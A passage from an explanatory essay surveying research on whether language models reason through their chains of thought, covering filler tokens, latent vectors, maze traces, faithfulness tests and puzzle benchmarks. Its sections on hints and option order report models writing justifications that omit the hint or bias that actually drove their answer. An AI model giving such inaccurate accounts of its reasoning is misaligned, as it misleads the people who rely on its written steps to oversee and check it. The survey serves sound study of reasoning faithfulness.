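The dots help because each one has its own activations, which the model can use to add two items. In the next layer, it can search at each dot for a third item that completes the sum, and at the final token it can check whether any search succeeded. To test whether the model was using the dots in a way like this, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On a version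 of the task easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of them were enough for a perfect score.

In a second task, the model had to count the pairs of items that add up to zero. Pfau and colleagues disguised the digits by shifting them, and revealed the shift only at the end of the list, so the model couldn't start adding as it read. Here the filler mostly repeated the list. Accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

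The models had difficulty learning to use dots. In the successful 3SUM experiments, half of the training examples had dots and half had a written chain that listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. No sum in such a chain depends on an earlier one, so a model can learn to compute them all in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Accuracy also did not improve in eight of nine runs when the written chains checked the first digits of three items and went on to the next digits only if those added up to zero, which is closer to how people work. In most explanations in ordinary text, later steps depend on earlier ones, so these explanations are unlikely to teach a model to use dots.

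Dots also can't do everything that written steps can. They are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many dots is still limited to TC⁰. If the standard conjecture is true, such a transformer can't follow five cups through a list of arbitrary length.

### Filler and repeated questions

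In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found no improvement from filler tokens in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Greenblatt tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) and found that the benefit begins with Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. He gave each model ten solved examples in the prompt and made it answer immediately, without the special training that Pfau and colleagues used.

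On 907 mostly easy competition problems in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 45% of the time. With the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, it was right 51% of the time. Dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use to fill a page, worked about as well as counting. So did giving the question five times. The results for generated arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations, varied more between models:

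| Model | Question only | Counting to 100 | Question given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |

Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse at arithmetic, though it had helped the same model with questions that required combining facts. Too much filler can also hurt performance. GPT-4.1's score fell from 15.8% to 11.0% when the count went up to 1,000.

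The filler has to come after the question. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, this is because a token's computation can't draw on later tokens, so filler at the start of a prompt can't be used to work on the question. This may also be why repeating the question helps. The model processes the opening words of the first copy without the rest of the question, but when it processes them again in the second copy, it can use the whole question.

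These gains are small next to those from a chain of thought. When Greenblatt allowed Opus 4.5 up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Extra room for parallel computation therefore accounts for little of the model's gain from writing out its reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rest comes from serial steps and how much from the content of the text, because a written chain provides both.

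The gain from filler also does not show that the model reasons while reading it. Greenblatt says his results are compatible with filler helping only with arithmetic, even in word problems. If a model used the extra tokens to run more of the heuristics it already uses for arithmetic, it would score higher without doing a new kind of computation.

The theorems leave the same question open for a larger class of problems. P includes sorting a list of names, which hardly anyone would call reasoning. It also includes working out everything that follows from a set of rules of the form "if p and q, then r", which is what a simple theorem prover does. With the right weights and a long enough chain, a transformer could do either. Critics who say that a fixed number of layers prevents a language model from carrying out long deductions are therefore wrong about a model that writes out its steps. But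 to show that a particular model actually makes deductions, someone has to find out what it does with the tokens.

### Passing vectors forward

Writing a token discards a lot of information. A forward pass ends with a vector, a long list of numbers, for the last token, but only one chosen token enters the next pass at the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. One token can therefore record the order of five cups, which takes 7 bits, but the order of twenty cups takes 62 bits and would need at least four tokens.

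In 2024 researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". This method feeds the model's final vector back in at the first layer as the next input, without first picking a token. After a number of these steps, the model switches back to producing words. A vector can hold the order of the cups just as a written line can, so this method also gets around the limit on the number of layers. In principle a vector can also represent several possible answers at once, whereas picking a token usually means settling on one.

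Training a model to use intermediate vectors instead of written steps is harder, because no text shows what the vectors should be. Coconut's training starts with written chains of thought and replaces the steps with vectors a few at a time. The model also has to compute the vectors one after another during training, while it can process all the tokens of a written chain at once.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses "latent thought" for this kind of computation, which happens between output tokens. It builds on research into looped transformers, another design that adds steps without adding tokens. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without more weights.

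The word "thought" in these names doesn't settle whether the models reason, and neither does "reasoning" in "reasoning model". But most of the philosophers' criteria could in principle apply to a process without words. The taking that Boghossian requires can be tacit, and the sentence-like parts that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require don't have to be English words, so a vector might have them. Brandom's account is the exception because it requires that other people can hold a speaker to a claim, which they can't do if nobody can read it.

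Vectors make it harder to find out which criteria a model meets. If a 96-layer model runs ten times before it writes a word, up to 960 layers of computation lie between one readable token and the next. Researchers would have to study the vectors themselves, for example by replacing one with a vector from a run in which the cups were in a different order.

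## Whether the written steps explain the answer

In the example of the wet streets, the man's conclusion depends on his memory that it rained. He would not have reached it if he had remembered a dry night. A chain of thought appears to support a model's answer in the same way. To find out whether it does, researchers have to ask separately whether the steps are valid, whether they cause the answer, and whether they report what caused it.

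A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, its arithmetic was valid, but the explanation came after the answer and described a method the model had not used. A model that used arbitrary words such as "marmalade" to track five cups would depend on its text, but readers could not check any of the steps. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer.

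### Mazes with the wrong traces

Reasoning written in ordinary language is hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every step. Their mazes were grids of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the model had to give a path from a start cell to a goal. A standard algorithm, A*, finds such paths. It keeps a list of cells to visit next and scores each one by adding the number of steps from the start to the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The algorithm visits the cell with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

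A written record of these operations, called a trace, can take the place of a chain of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes and their correct paths. Some models saw only the mazes and paths. Others also saw the correct A* trace before each path. For a further group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a trace from a different maze. They then tested all the models on new mazes:

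| Text before the path in training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Trace from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, yet they found about as many paths as the models trained on correct ones. In a second set of models, trained on more open mazes, those trained on shuffled traces did much better than those trained on correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). In the table's first column, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised the score in the middle row to 89.6% and the score below it to 99.5%. The model trained on shuffled traces still produced no valid traces.

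Models trained on correct traces still sometimes reached the right path after an invalid trace. This was rare for familiar mazes, where 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid trace. In a smaller experiment with mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, the figure fell to 51.8%. But the checker rejects a whole trace for one wrong operation, and a longer trace has more operations that could be wrong, so many of the rejected traces may have been mostly right.

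The experiment shows that traces can improve accuracy without being valid, but it is less clear why. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model needs a consistent pattern in its training data, because a mixture of correct and shuffled traces worked worse than either kind alone. The extra tokens may also have let the model do more computation in parallel, as rows of dots did in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues. Neither explanation implies that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. To test that, someone would have to alter a trace while the model is producing it and see whether the path changes.

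The result was also weaker in Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text. After further training on mazes, it solved 99.3% of those with long corridors when it had learned from correct traces, 76.6% with shuffled traces and 78.2% with the paths alone and no traces. On caves with loops, however, the version trained without traces did best. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because shuffled traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% measured before the extra training. But training on the paths alone raised it just as much.

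### Changing one step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested which steps cause an answer by changing them one at a time. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and made the model answer immediately after it. They measured how much the change moved the probability of the answer the model gives after its full chain of thought. Because a step may repeat what earlier steps contain, they ran the test again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

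Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are also altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205. The model hardly needed this step when the earlier ones were intact, but the step contains enough information to affect the answer without them.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly changed its accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers deleted the high-scoring steps.

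A step that has no effect on the answer can still be useful. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second addition is a real check as long as a different total would have made her look again. Some of the models' checks fail this test. In one example, the model had written a correct check of its earlier work, but when the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps, it gave a wrong answer despite the check.

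Making a model answer early can also hide the importance of a step that affects the answer through later steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers from the first group with those from the continuations in the second group where the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. Calculations mattered most when the researchers forced an early answer, but a plan had often already determined which calculations the model would do.

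One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for the answer 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it began converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, noted the conflict with 20, and rechecked its arithmetic. It then explained that 6 is 0110 in binary and that the number's leading zero doesn't count. Continuations that included the thirteenth sentence were much more likely to end in the right answer than those without it. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance.

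In this example the answer does seem to depend on the written steps, and the steps are valid. The example comes from a study of 20 chains of thought by one model with 14 billion weights. The researchers picked problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to make a difference.

### Easy and hard questions

The role of the text seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a correct chain of thought and had the model continue from there. They used Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on three sets of questions:

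| Questions | Correct without a planted error | Wrong after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in the word problems were numerical and the other errors were not, which could have explained part of the difference. But when Jia and Mu put numerical errors into a harder task, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

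A right answer after a planted error can mean that the model didn't use the step, or that it caught the mistake and used the rest of the text. On the word problems, the model explicitly corrected the error only 1.6% of the time and usually continued with the right numbers. A wrong answer is easier to interpret, because it usually shows that the model relied on the step. Boghossian requires such reliance, but it isn't enough, because an association could also lead from a false step to a false answer.

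In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict the model's final choice among four options from its activations partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the model and made it choose, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

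On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced choices were highly accurate from the beginning, well before a reader could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The forced choices show that the model can already use what the probe detects.

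Boppana and colleagues call the text a model writes after its answer is settled "performative". The word suggests an act for an audience, which they didn't test. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to shorten this extra text, which may be enough to explain it.

### Hints that the text leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought reports the cause of an answer, researchers need to know the cause, so they usually add one themselves. In 2023 Turpin and co-workers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples with the options ordered so that (A) was always right. The models then often chose (A) for a new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications for it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the justifications never mentioned the order of the options.

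Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated (A). When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

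Young ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for the type mentioned least to 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. These figures are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

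Whether researchers find a mention of the hint also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the answer. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases the models mentioned the hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer.

The test may be losing its value for newer models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used the clues much less often than earlier models, "making our existing assessments less informative". The post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes this and disagrees.

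*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. A chain of thought may leave out the professor and still correctly describe other factors in the answer. This is a fair defence of the text as a partial report, but these tests count only cases in which the model changed its answer after seeing the hint, so the omitted hint is often what caused the change.

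### Steps the model can't do without

A model has little need to write about a hint it can use in a single forward pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises this objection to the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR checked three of Anthropic's hints and found that all the models it tested could work them out immediately.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided. One clue was an email exchange about a riddle in which a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. The pasta was therefore 11 inches long, and a later email says to add 4 to get the answer, 15. METR classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model solved it no more than 1% of the time when it had to respond at once.

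In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of solving it. Even in those three, METR may have misjudged whether the model needed the chain of thought.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented chain of thought. The clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model attributes the numbers to a dream, multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This chain of thought fails the strict standard because it is wrong about where the numbers came from, but passes the looser one because it shows the calculation. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. The text can therefore show how a model calculated something without reliably showing why it did that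 calculation.

METR used a prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and notes that this may also have made them mention the clues more often. Still, the result fits Merrill and Sabharwal's account, in which models use the tokens to store intermediate results. Those tokens don't have to be readable, and METR says it has no guarantee that they will be, but in its experiments they nearly always were.

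This suggests thinking of the text as a tool for the model, and METR compares it to a scratchpad. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and co-workers, who call the text an "externalized computational state", not a message to a reader. A shopkeeper's sums on the back of an envelope explain the total because he needed them to get it, even though he wrote them only for himself.

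### The case against "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to describing the written steps as thinking at all. They argue that the description is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, gives people false confidence, and may be leading researchers in fruitless directions.

Kambhampati and colleagues consider it wishful to treat a model's written steps as thinking, because models train on a great deal of human writing and can reproduce phrases such as "hmm" and "wait a minute" without the phrases serving the same purpose. DeepSeek had singled out an "aha moment" in its model's text. The researchers reply that a person says "aha" when something has suddenly changed inside them, while a model has no such internal state and its next forward pass differs only in having one more token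 as input.

This argument leaves out the activations that led the model to produce the token. Boppana and colleagues looked for sudden realisations, backtracking and second thoughts in the text, and found them almost only in responses where the probe recorded a large shift in the likely answer. That is hard to explain if the phrases are just a habit of style. But the phrases and the shifts didn't consistently occur at the same point, so an "aha" may not mark when the likely answer changed.

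To support their point that evidence is lacking, Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze experiments and a similar study of question answering. In that study, pretrained models that learned from incorrect intermediate steps did better than those that learned from correct ones. Both studies show that a right answer is poor evidence of valid steps. Neither contradicts Bogdan and colleagues, who studied whether a model's own steps affected its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research of that kind from their criticism. They also say that the tokens can, but don't have to, have a meaning that people understand, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests.

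Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence that chains of thought create false confidence comes from an experiment with people who could not check the answers themselves. Participants who saw a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. This problem would remain even if the chain of thought did produce the answer, because one that causes a wrong answer can be just as persuasive. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself, with an independent program where possible.

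They cite studies that treat the length of the text as a measure of effort as an example of fruitless research. They took a transformer trained on complicated mazes and gave it 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost at once. The model found the path in only 5 of them, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The length reflected how unfamiliar the problem was rather than its difficulty.

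Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a given task and model, some additional text makes a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter. The proposal explains how shuffled traces could help. But a correct calculation added to the prompt also makes a correct answer more likely, so the proposal doesn't rule out reasoning. In the problem about binary digits, the specific number in the text, 419,430, mattered a good deal.

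Supporters of reasoning models also object that small models trained on mazes may behave differently from the leading commercial ones. The results for Qwen3-8B partly support this objection, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta accepted that negative findings about a model's abilities might not apply to the newest systems. But size alone doesn't remove the problem, since Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 trillion weights and still found many decorative steps.

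Outsiders can't easily check whether the written steps explain a commercial model's answer, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw text of those steps. Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind one of the company's mathematical proofs, but OpenAI had released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary may explain the proof well, but it can't show which of the original steps the model depended on.

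### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1977 paper, "Telling More Than We Can Know", the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, the order of the options influenced the models that Turpin and co-workers tested, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

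If an inaccurate report ruled out reasoning, people would often not count as reasoning either. Boghossian's account avoids this by separating a person's reason from their report of it. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint therefore doesn't show that the model failed to reason.

The comparison doesn't help anyone who wants to use a model's written steps as proof that it reasons. We don't rely on people's explanations alone to establish that they can reason, and reading the shoppers' explanations more closely wouldn't show how they chose. The comparison is also inexact, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. A chain of thought is more like what a person writes while working through a long sum, and researchers can test its role by changing a line and seeing whether the answer changes.

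## What failures on puzzles and success in mathematics show

Researchers who can't read a commercial model's raw chain of thought can still test its answers, and much of the public dispute is about those answers. Critics point to simple problems that models get wrong and conclude that the models only match patterns. Supporters point to proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Each side infers how a model works from how well it performs, so critics have to assume that a reasoner would never make certain mistakes, and supporters have to assume that only a reasoner could produce certain results.

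### Changing a problem without changing its logic

If a model solves word problems by reasoning, changing the names and numbers in them shouldn't matter much. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested ranged from open models with 2 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

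Another test added a detail that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Details like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

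Later work weakens part of this evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with changed names and numbers on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Performance changed significantly in only 8 models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the effect in half of those cases. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant details, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distracting text was added to the same 100 problems.

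Newer commercial models also do well on altered versions of harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which rearrange the text on the page. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with publicly available weights lost much more accuracy, and some scored zero on problems changed in certain ways, though these models did fairly well when the wording was changed.

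Large models have also failed on much simpler problems. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In 60 trials for each pair of numbers, GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. Models reliably answered control questions about the same families, including how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

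The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers used in the problem. All three came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the study doesn't show whether current models have the same weakness.

Højer's measures of invariance would detect this kind of instability. Shea's content-general computation requires using one procedure for every version of the question, and the instability is good evidence that GPT-4 did not do so. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had no such procedure, because a misleading association might have overridden it, much as beliefs about the world interfered with the syllogism circuit in GPT-2.

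Melanie Mitchell describes a similar pattern in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero. In a test devised by Wu and co-workers, GPT-4 was very good at working out what ordinary Python programs would print, but much worse when told to assume an otherwise identical language that counts from one. A programmer who understood the code should be able to adjust easily. GPT-4 still often beat chance on such altered tasks, and Wu and co-workers concluded that memorisation and reasoning can exist side by side in the same model.

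### Riddles without the trick

Memorised text can make a model's answers worse. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the riddle no longer needs a trick. They wrote 30 pairs like this and tested them on 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

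| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

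The question "How is this possible?" hints at a trick even when there isn't one, but people read the same words and mostly gave the literal answer. A more serious limitation is that the models answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught the mistake by working through the riddle. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

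### Towers and river crossings

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made puzzles bigger while keeping their rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and getting pairs of people across a river. A program checked every move.

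The researchers tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that don't write a long chain of thought. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, every model scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included a correct algorithm.

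In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment. He rejected another explanation, that even a small error rate ruins a long list of moves, because it assumes that models can't recognise their own limits and adapt to them. That explanation still has some merit. The table below applies it to a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time, using Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

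| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about one in a billion |

The score collapses between five and ten disks, although the model chooses its moves in the same way throughout. This undermines a test for whether a model is reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should collapse. But under the paper's own formula, which also gives the table's last column, a steady error rate leads to a collapse.

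However, a steady error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results. If the error rate were steady, the first mistake should come, on average, at about the same point in any long puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the collapse either, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when the researchers removed the randomness.

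The evidence is weak for Lawsen's claim that limits on output length caused the failures. Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens left room for the moves of a 12-disk puzzle, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before reaching the limit. He thinks they cut their answers short, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had difficulty at around eight disks.

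Lawsen was right that Apple had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Apple's researchers later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs, and with a boat for four it could solve puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

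Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard exercise in computer science, so they may have memorised it. The result shows that a model can state the method without being able to carry out all 32,767 moves by itself. Apple's researchers argue that a system that can't follow steps it has been given lacks a basic part of reasoning.

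Splitting up the work can make a language model's moves far more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system handled each move with separate runs of a language model, which voted on what the move should be. The models could find the next move, and the voting kept their occasional mistakes from affecting later moves.

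### Do newer models still collapse?

Tests show that models released after Apple's study can solve harder puzzles but still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with several levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, but it solved one kind of logic puzzle at every level up to the sixth, while most other models failed that puzzle from the third level on. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine logic puzzles for which GPT-5 solved every example at the lowest level of difficulty and none at the highest.

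Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", but added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The studies above tested models older than GPT-5.5, so they can't settle whether he is right. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on puzzles written by people. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. Current models still fail on many puzzles, but this test doesn't measure whether their accuracy collapses as a single puzzle gets steadily larger.

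Kambhampati instead says that Apple found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps they can follow after their training, and that newer models have extended it without learning the underlying algorithm. An improvement from eight disks to twelve would fit both his view and Bubeck's, so researchers would have to test puzzles much longer than any in a model's training to tell the two apart.

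### Letters and coloured grids

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can know exactly what was in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and co-workers at Arizona State University trained a transformer with about 600,000 weights on strings of letters. One operation might move each letter forward in the alphabet, turning "A B C D" into "B C D E". The training examples combined such operations and wrote out the result of each step.

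The model often failed when a question combined two familiar operations in a new way, and tended instead to carry out a similar combination it had seen in training. It also did worse when a question needed slightly more steps than the training examples, or contained a meaningless extra token. The researchers concluded that its apparent reasoning was a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. More training fixed each failure, but only for the kind of question that the training covered.

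The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, doubts that the result applies to large models. He argues that the model is far too small, that its task never requires it to abandon one approach and try another, and that the researchers didn't compare it with people, who also struggle outside their field. The objection about size is a good one, but even small models can generalise in some tasks. The 12-layer transformer that learned to follow variables, for example, could do so in programs it had never seen. The mirage experiment shows that a model can learn to write steps without gaining a general ability to combine them, but it is weak evidence about models with a million times as many weights.

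At the Santa Fe Institute, Mitchell and her co-workers tested much larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on visual analogies. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for both the rule and the answer. The models got many answers right, but their rules often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine, rather than on the idea the puzzle was designed to test. For example, a rule might mention the numbers that encode the colours when the intended idea is about objects and their positions.

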